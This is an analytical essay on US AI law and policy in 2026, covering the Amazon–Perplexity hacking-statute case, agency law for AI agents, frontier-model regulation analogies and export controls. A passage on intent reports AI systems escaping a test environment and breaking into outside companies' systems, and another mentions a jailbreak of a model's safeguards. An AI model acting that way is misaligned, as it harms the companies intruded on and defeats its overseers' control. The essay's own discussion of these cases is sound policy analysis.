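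Most earlier disputes were about authorization. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company that combined people's social media accounts kept using Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company also needed Facebook's permission. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank, which can turn him away despite the friend's consent.

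In March 2026 a federal trial judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, applied that precedent to the Assistant. She found that Amazon would probably win because a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

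On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion did not address authorization, because the panel thought Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. Smith found no "perfect analogue" in earlier hacking cases. He reasoned that the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On this reading, it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help.

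Even if the agent is a tool and not a person, it is not necessarily the user's tool. The definition of "whoever" that the judges cited includes companies, so Perplexity could have been the one using it. The judges decided the point by looking at where the requests came from. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but they held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. They did not adopt the Safari comparison, and Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that they did not settle which analogy was right.

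Courts also interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's reading could have made criminals of ordinary shoppers for helping Perplexity's agent get in. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports the judges' view that blocking the Assistant would leave shoppers with less choice and hold back a "nascent technology" without need. The judges wrote this when considering whether an injunction would serve the public, after finding that Perplexity was probably not breaking the law, so it did not settle what "access" means. Calling the technology "nascent" is also an argument for patience, much like comparing New York's chatbot to early MapQuest.

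The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. On 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court.

### Whose errand is it?

A ruling that depends on where the software runs may not last. Wu points out that many agents now run on their makers' servers, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does on its own "virtual computer." A shopper would notice no difference, but the company might then count as the one accessing the site. At the appeal hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that everything stops without a connection to Perplexity, so the user cannot be acting alone. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on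 the shopper's own machine, which would be unlikely to satisfy Amazon. Traffic from the shopper's computer also doesn't prove that the shopper is in charge, since a company could send the browser instructions the shopper never asked for.

The law of agency offers a better test. An agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, who is responsible within limits for what the agent does. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) proposes that a person who borrows a password should be able to rely on the owner's permission only while acting as the owner's agent. Kerr draws on a case in which a man gave an employee his house key so that the employee could feed his pets, a kind of permission that covers only that errand.

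Wu extends the idea to AI companies. Courts would presume that a company whose agent is following a user's instructions shares the user's permission to enter. Amazon could rebut the presumption by showing that the company used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting prices for its own product. This test depends on what the agent did, so it would give the same answer wherever the software ran. Its weakness is that Amazon never sees the shopper's instruction. Wu replies that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest as evidence in a lawsuit, but suing is a slow and expensive way to find out whom an agent is acting for.

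Wu accepts that a shop need not admit everyone who comes on an honest errand, and would leave the matter to contract. Amazon can close the accounts of customers who break its terms, and a footnote in the opinion confirms that it may regulate access that way. Retailers have a reason to avoid closing accounts, because they lose a customer each time. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, worries that if every website can set conditions on the software people use, customers could incur legal liability without knowing it.

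News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, told the court that news organisations cannot stay in business online unless they can manage access to their content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others supported Perplexity, and after the ruling the EFF said that big companies too often use the hacking statute to bully smaller ones that make useful tools. Amazon has interests on both sides, because its "Buy for Me" feature sends an agent to other retailers' sites.

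### Companies that blamed the software, and one that became an agent

Despite its name, an AI agent is not an agent in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law that Wu quotes, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Courts therefore look for the person or company behind the software.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares and was told he could claim the discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow that, and it refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and ordered the airline to compensate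 Moffatt under the existing law of negligent misrepresentation.

In *Mobley v. Workday* the word "agent" made a software company easier to sue. Derek Mobley said that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected more than a hundred of his applications, and he alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. American employment statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, so the agent would be the company, not its software. If Lin had seen only a tool used by the employers, as the Ninth Circuit saw a tool used by the shopper, Workday could have left the employers to answer the claims alone.

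The European Parliament considered the opposite approach in a 2017 resolution, which asked the European Commission to look at giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not propose the status. A robot has only the money someone gives it, so the status could protect its maker more than the people it injured, much as Air Canada's argument would have protected the airline.

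### When nobody chose the harmful act

Agency law works well when software does roughly what someone asked, but less well when it does something nobody wanted. Under *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834, a master is liable for harm a servant does on the master's business, but not for harm the servant does on a frolic of his own. In the second case the injured person can still sue the servant, but they could not sue an AI agent that departed from its task.

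A second difficulty is applying laws that require intent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses two incidents disclosed in July 2026. An OpenAI system found a previously unknown flaw in its test environment, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models, told that their surroundings were simulated, entered real companies' systems because of a configuration error. According to Techdirt, the general view is that neither company is likely to have broken the hacking statute, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. If an employee had done the same for an employer, a court could have asked what the employee intended. The law firm Shumaker expects the same problem with every statute that depends on what a person "knows" or "intends".

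Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Wu cites, propose a way round the missing intent, which is to judge whoever uses an AI program by objective standards of conduct. A court would ask whether a careful company would have connected the test to the internet, not what the model meant to do. Victims could then win compensation under existing negligence law. Objective standards would be a harsh basis for criminal punishment, which usually requires a guilty state of mind, so a legislature that wanted prosecutions would probably have to write a new offence.

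### "Decides", "reasons" and "learns"

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) examined eleven legal, policy and industry texts and found AI agents described with terms that suggest a mind, like "reason", "decide" and "judgment calls". They argue that this language leads regulators to supervise a judgement the software does not have, when they should check what its developer lets it do, such as which databases it can open and which purchases it can make without confirmation.

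Their best example is the verb "learn". Guidance from New South Wales describes agents that adapt continuously through learning, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed once a company has deployed it. Often the agent only appears to learn because a program retrieves stored text and adds it to the next prompt. A regulator who took the verb literally would look for changes in the model and might neglect the stored personal data.

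The argument is weaker for the other verbs. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition describes the system as "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", which suggests how hard it is to describe an agent without such verbs. Lawyers also say that a company "decided" something without believing that it has a mind. And human verbs do not always distract from permissions. The UK's data protection regulator, which Osmond and Jego criticise for such language, also warned about agents "being given access to personal data beyond what is necessary", which is a warning about the people who grant the access.

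Osmond and Jego also write that an agent's instructions, its permissions and the program around it strictly limit its behaviour. The OpenAI incident is a reason not to rely on those limits, because the model got out through a flaw its developers did not know about. Regulators therefore need tests of what a system does under pressure as well as a list of what it may do. Words like "plans" are a convenient shorthand for what those tests find.

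Using human verbs for AI agents is most harmful when it hides who is responsible. "The agent decides which product to buy" is harmless in a rule that requires the company to get the shopper's confirmation before paying. In a company's terms of service, the same sentence could help the company argue, as Air Canada in effect did about its chatbot, that the agent is responsible for its own actions.

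## Nuclear weapon, medicine or electricity: rules for the most capable models

Few existing laws let anyone stop the release of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, even if they fail a regulator's tests. Some people propose licensing, which would bar companies from building or selling these models until an authority approves them. Those who want governments to control who builds frontier models tend to compare them to nuclear weapons, and those who want tests before release compare them to medicines. Opponents of both ideas often compare AI to electricity, which governments let people use for almost anything.

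### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Days later he and two colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The proposed body would likewise inspect the largest AI projects, test them against safety standards and restrict what their developers could release.

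The comparison puts survival ahead of open research and competition. It also implies a large legal gap, since no treaty gives anyone these powers over AI. The Institute for Law & AI observes that people who propose copying an existing body bring assumptions about which of AI's problems need global governance. Copying the IAEA suggests a need to check on rivals, while copying CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together, suggests a need to share research. Altman himself moved away from licensing, telling senators in May 2025 that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

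Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew a different lesson from nuclear history in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). During the Cold War, each superpower expected devastating retaliation if it launched a nuclear attack. The paper argues that a similar balance exists in AI and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It predicts that if one government seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. The paper also recommends that governments track advanced AI chips as they track fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need.

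The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but a government would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, based on a guess about its progress. If the guess was wrong, the government might bomb a data centre that was only training a translation program.

### Chips, models and uranium

The nuclear comparison also appears in the dispute over selling chips to China. In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, sell its H200 processors there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In the longer version of the comparison, quoted in eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), the seller brags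 that Boeing made the casings, which mocks the idea that the sale is harmless if an American company profits. Amodei was criticising a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out, but Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has an even plainer interest. He sharply criticised earlier export controls in May 2025, when Nvidia announced a $4.5 billion loss on inventory because it could no longer sell its H20 chip in China (Fortune (2025)). *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a less self-interested case against strict controls. It argues that American firms need revenue from China to develop their next products, and that buyers who cannot get American technology will turn to inferior alternatives, which will then improve. The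 argument makes little sense for nuclear weapons, which nobody recommends selling to fund better ones, so whether it applies to chips depends on how much chips resemble nuclear weapons.

A chip is closer to the equipment or material needed to make a nuclear weapon than to the weapon itself, a distinction that Amodei's comparison leaves out. The table therefore compares nuclear weapons separately with chips and with the models trained on them.

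| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Advanced AI chip | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make | Few companies can make them, but they make millions | Needs only enough computers to run it |
| Detection | Inspectors can find traces of uranium, and sensors pick up test explosions | Large data centres are easy to see, but outsiders cannot tell what they compute | A copy fits on a few disk drives |
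| Cost of another copy | Each bomb needs its own material | Each chip needs factory time | Almost nothing |
| Civilian use | Most power stations use uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb | The same chip can train a weather model or a chatbot | The same answer can help a defender or an attacker |

The nuclear comparison fits chips fairly well, since governments can count them and watch the few factories that make them. It fits a model only while the developer keeps the parameters secure on its own servers. Once a developer publishes the parameters, no inspector can get them back. The day after the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model that any company could download and run, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own downloadable model a day later.

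The nuclear comparison is weakest for civilian use. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and most power stations use uranium enriched far less than a bomb requires, so inspectors can enforce a limit between the two levels. AI has no similar measure. For example, to fix a flaw in a program, a model must first find it, and an attacker could exploit the same flaw.

### "Proven safe, just like an FDA drug"

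A pharmaceutical company in the United States usually tests a new drug on a few volunteers, then on some patients, then on many more, comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. It cannot sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it for a particular use. A similar rule for AI would put public safety ahead of early access and put the burden of proof on the developer. It would almost certainly require a new statute, since no American agency has such power over software in general.

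The Trump administration had promised to free AI from regulation, but its officials became worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which future models that could create vulnerabilities would reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

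Hassett's standard is stricter than the FDA's. The agency approves chemotherapy drugs that make patients very ill, because for people with cancer the benefit can outweigh the harm. It can weigh the two only because the company has named the disease the drug is meant to treat. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a regulator would have to weigh its usefulness for hacking against its usefulness for homework, medical records and everything else.

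Regulators could still run something like a clinical trial for one danger at a time. To study hacking, they could give half of a group of amateurs a new model and the other half tools already on the market, then compare how many in each half break into a practice network. This would measure how much the model adds to existing tools, which matters more than whether it contains dangerous information. The result would go out of date sooner than a drug trial's, because a pill's molecule stays the same, while users find new ways round a model's safeguards and developers connect it to new tools. There is also no licensed professional controlling the public's access to the model, as a doctor does with a prescription drug.

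On 10 June 2026, Amodei proposed a narrower scheme of "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. The government could then block models with unacceptable risks, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026) likened to grounding unsafe aeroplanes. Testing for a short list of catastrophes avoids having to prove a model safe for every purpose, which is impossible. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

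*The Trump administration's opponents of licensing* had a ready answer to Hassett in the FDA's own record.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe. It argues that officials get the blame when an approved drug hurts someone, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. It adds that large firms can survive delays that would ruin a start-up, and that requiring prior approval of a tool for producing speech may violate the First Amendment.

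The point about blame is good and would apply to any agency that approved models. The essay's figures are less convincing. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes with the 10 to 15 months a model stays current, but the drug's years are counted from its discovery, and most of them pass before the FDA receives an application. The FDA's review usually takes about a year or less. Even that would take up most of the time a model stays current, so an AI regulator would need to finish its reviews in weeks.

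### The motor and the blender

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep learning team, has long called AI the new electricity. In 2024 he used a related comparison to argue against SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models. He said that an electric motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that legislators would do better to regulate the blender than the motor. The comparison emphasizes the useful things people might build. It also implies that existing law is mostly enough, because rules on medical devices, weapons and fraud already cover many of these uses.

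SB 1047 applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass deaths. The bill did not require a licence. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. His reasoning was close to Ng's, although many other opponents had lobbied him too.

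Ng's comparison has two weaknesses. An attacker can use a motor as a part in a bomb, but a model may also supply the skill the attacker lacks. Electricity is also regulated. Power stations need permits, electricians must follow wiring codes, and a manufacturer is liable if its motor catches fire. Similar rules for AI would mean a good deal of regulation of developers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories, which took decades. If AI spreads at a similar pace, societies will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience (withstanding harm and recovering from it) over non-proliferation (keeping a technology from spreading). They think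 non-proliferation would fail because too many people know how to train models, and that attempting it would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a single failure could affect everyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a developer is often badly placed to prevent harm. A model that writes a sales email cannot detect whether the sender is a swindler, but an email service can check the sender's address and the links. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

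The email example does not apply easily to software flaws, because a model can find a flaw in minutes, while a rural hospital may take months to install the fix. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, nevertheless reached a conclusion like Narayanan and Kapoor's. He told Fox Business in May 2026 that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American systems instead of constraining American companies. If he was right, holding back one American model would gain a few months at most. But defenders can use those months if they get the model first and somebody keeps it from everyone else in the meantime, so resilience in this case depends on a short period of non-proliferation.

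### From a voluntary review to an export licence

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. It cannot stop a release, but the law makes it easier for outsiders to criticise a company's decision to release a model. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, since they also favour rules that produce evidence about risks.

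Hassett's comparison did not last long in Washington. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked draft order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to certain models 90 days before launch. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down Hassett's remark, and the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump still postponed the signing on 21 May, shortly before it was due, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had each spoken to him in the hours before.

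He signed a revised version on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with a secret test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also promotes resilience by creating a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws and telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools.

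Altman, who had once asked for licences, posted that the order "gets the balance right", according to Lawfare. Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, praised it for not turning AI into "a licensed industry" but warned that the review could still become a way to control releases. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the order ruled out an FDA for AI while creating what such an agency would need, a government measure of when a model has become dangerous. In Just Security, another critic thought the order's main flaw was that developers could decline to take part.

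Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

Export law could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and he doubts that they fit. The model's parameters are the clearest candidate for controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. The government could try to control particular answers,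 such as help with a cyberattack, but that would not obviously justify cutting off every foreign user. Remote use of American software has not traditionally counted as an export, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover it. Tech Policy Press traces the problem to export law's assumption that one party transfers an identifiable item to another, whereas a chatbot is a service that anyone can use at any time.

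The two sides also disagreed about what the model resembled. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which Sacks said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and other public models could find the same ones. Anthropic objected to "recalling" a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users. People normally use that word for cars and toys. The R Street Institute compared the model to software, writing that every AI model has flaws needing repair "just like all software". Treating the model as a weapon made a single jailbreak an emergency, while treating it as software made the jailbreak a routine bug to fix.

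### Did the government create a licence?

The restrictions ended in stages. Tech Policy Press reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first told Anthropic that "a license will no longer be required" for a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

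Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. He says OpenAI complied with a request because it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. The Center often opposes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as a licensing scheme that was voluntary in name only.

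"Licensing" was literally true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since foreigners could not use them without an export licence. Using the word for GPT-5.6 requires an inference about why OpenAI agreed. Two episodes within a month are also little evidence of a system, and in June the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But the word fits better the longer developers wait for permission the law does not require.

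Of the three comparisons, nuclear weapons best fit the legal tool the department used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) argues that this was most likely its power to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used such letters to block chip sales to China. The setting was also one of national security, since the NSA ran the tests and classified the results. However, the government never had the control over AI that it has over plutonium, and Z.ai's model was available for download throughout.

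Officials' next steps looked more like drug regulation. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. GPT-5.6 went to selected partners before the public, much as a drug goes to trial patients first. But a company that applies to the FDA knows which trials it must run, gets reasons for a refusal and can challenge it in court. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specifics about the security concern. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS), and the Cato Institute (2026) complained that developers had no public standard for what makes a model safe. Görgen adds that Congress created the FDA and the public can read its evaluations, while the NSA's work is secret by default.

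The electricity comparison had the most influence on what governments chose not to do. California did not restrict releases, and the White House included a disclaimer of licensing in the June order. The comparison's advocates lost the argument in practice when officials thought they faced an urgent danger, because a policy of regulating uses gives a government no immediate way to act against a model when it learns of a jailbreak.

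Several of those who disagree about June want Congress to write the missing rules. Anthropic wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Rozenshtein wants meaningful standards. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress. All three proposals would keep the power to block a model and add the safeguards that drug companies already have. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published its voluntary framework by October 2026, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

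## Race and Super Intelligence: the vocabulary of US federal policy

The federal government has described its AI policy as a race since 2025, and in September 2026 it also gave AI a new official name, "Super Intelligence". When Trump postponed the June 2026 order on frontier models, he was worried, according to Fortune, that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. That worry comes from seeing AI as a race between countries. Unlike the comparisons with medicines and search engines, the race metaphor has no rules attached, so it influences policy only through how it frames the issue.

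### Sputnik and the space race

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. That July his administration published its AI policy, *Winning the Race*. Its opening lines describe a race for global dominance that the country must win "just like we won the space race".

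The race metaphor puts speed first, along with the national strength that the winner expects to gain. It makes anything that takes time look like a delay, including safety tests, public consultations and lawsuits. It also leaves out complaints unrelated to competition with China, such as that of a resident who lost her housing support because of a city's chatbot.

Sputnik is also an odd precedent for deregulation. The United States responded to the satellite by founding NASA and funding science teaching and student loans, so the comparison suggests new public agencies and more public spending. Trump's November 2025 order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which put the Department of Energy in charge of building AI tools for science, is closer to that history. It also begins with a "race for global technology dominance". In the debate over state AI laws, however, people used the race to argue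 that government should do less.

### The race as an argument against state laws

OpenAI linked the AI race to regulation in a March 2025 submission to the White House. It warned that DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was narrow, and asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. The submission also defended training on copyrighted work.

In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. The Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On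 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because Cruz voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Trump returned to the subject in December with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he wrote that to win the race American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he put pressure on the states, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue them over their AI laws. The law firm Miller Johnson lists other measures, including conditions on the remaining broadband money, possible conditions on other grants, and a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The broadband condition resembled the one the Senate had removed five months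 earlier.

Some of the order's objections had nothing to do with speed. Trump complained that Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers, and he wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Those complaints would be just as strong or weak if China had no AI industry, but the race made them seem urgent. The order also exempted child safety laws from the override of state laws that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, although a child safety law can delay a product as much as any other.

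Colorado's switch to a narrower law doesn't show that the order worked, since the governor and many companies had wanted changes since 2024.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race creates risks of its own. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to hurry, cut corners on safety and stop sharing information. The rival sees this and does the same, so the belief helps create the race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI as a shared undertaking instead. Their worry has a precedent in the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that American politicians warned of in the late 1950s. The United States expanded its arsenal, although it was already ahead.

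The best defence of the metaphor is that countries are competing over AI whatever anyone calls it. In 2017 the Chinese government set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, years before *Winning the Race*. A lead can also be valuable even if the race has no end. The first country to have a model that finds software flaws can repair its own systems, or attack someone else's, before others catch up. A government that is ahead also has more room to slow down, and more to offer in negotiations over safety rules, than one that is behind.

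Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh could accept all of this, because their point is that language affects how recklessly the competitors behave. Nobody has measured that effect. Even if the defence is right, it doesn't establish how much delay a particular rule causes. Making a bank explain a refused loan within 30 days does not slow the training of a frontier model. A 90-day government review before release might delay one, so that delay is worth counting. In a November 2026 television interview, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), Trump said he doesn't "mind guardrails" as long as they don't leave the country "in a deep second position". Anyone applying that standard would have to estimate the delay each rule causes, and most state AI laws would probably meet it.

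The administration also uses the argument abroad. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

### A new name for the same systems

Trump first asked for a new name for AI at the July 2025 "Winning the AI Race" summit, which launched the plan. "I don't like anything that's artificial," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. In 2026 he polled his followers on X, offering "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" as alternatives. On 29 September he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI"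 in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. His stated reason was that today's systems do much more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

The order uses the existing legal definition of AI to define Super Intelligence. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The software that refused the nurse a car loan would therefore be Super Intelligence, as would the New York chatbot that got the city's housing law wrong. Statutes, regulations and existing contracts keep the old term. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the legal definition has not changed. Kratsios had until 28 November to propose a new definition.

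Trump had previously renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War by order. *The Department of War?* (2025), an article on Military.com, explains that statutes and contracts must still use the old name. That change confused few people because both names belong to one department. But "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Researchers and AI companies use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), Tony Thorne, who writes about language, reproduces ChatGPT's answer when he asked which term it preferred. It chose "AI", saying the other term can make a prediction sound like a description.

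The objection is a good one. If a health department renamed all medicines "cures", the rules on which medicines people may sell would stay the same, but patients and doctors would read its leaflets differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). An official comparing bids should ask how often each system is wrong, but the name implies that it is exceptionally good. Langer and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that the name affects trust, though "Super Intelligence" was not among the ten labels they tested.

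The name "super intelligence" may well also lead people to want stricter rules, if they believe it means the government is buying machines cleverer than any human. Trump himself said in December that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

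Agencies have adopted the term unevenly. Three days after the order, the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence", but by the end of October it had become "SI.gov". Companies now have to work with both vocabularies. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out that "SI" will appear in federal documents while state laws, contracts and companies' own policies still refer to "AI". Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "AI".

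Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", so the choice of term now also signals loyalty. That makes the new name harder to discuss on its merits and may explain some of the resistance to it.

### The Accord's deadlines

On the day of the order, technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "morally binding" pact. Vice President Vance said that day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

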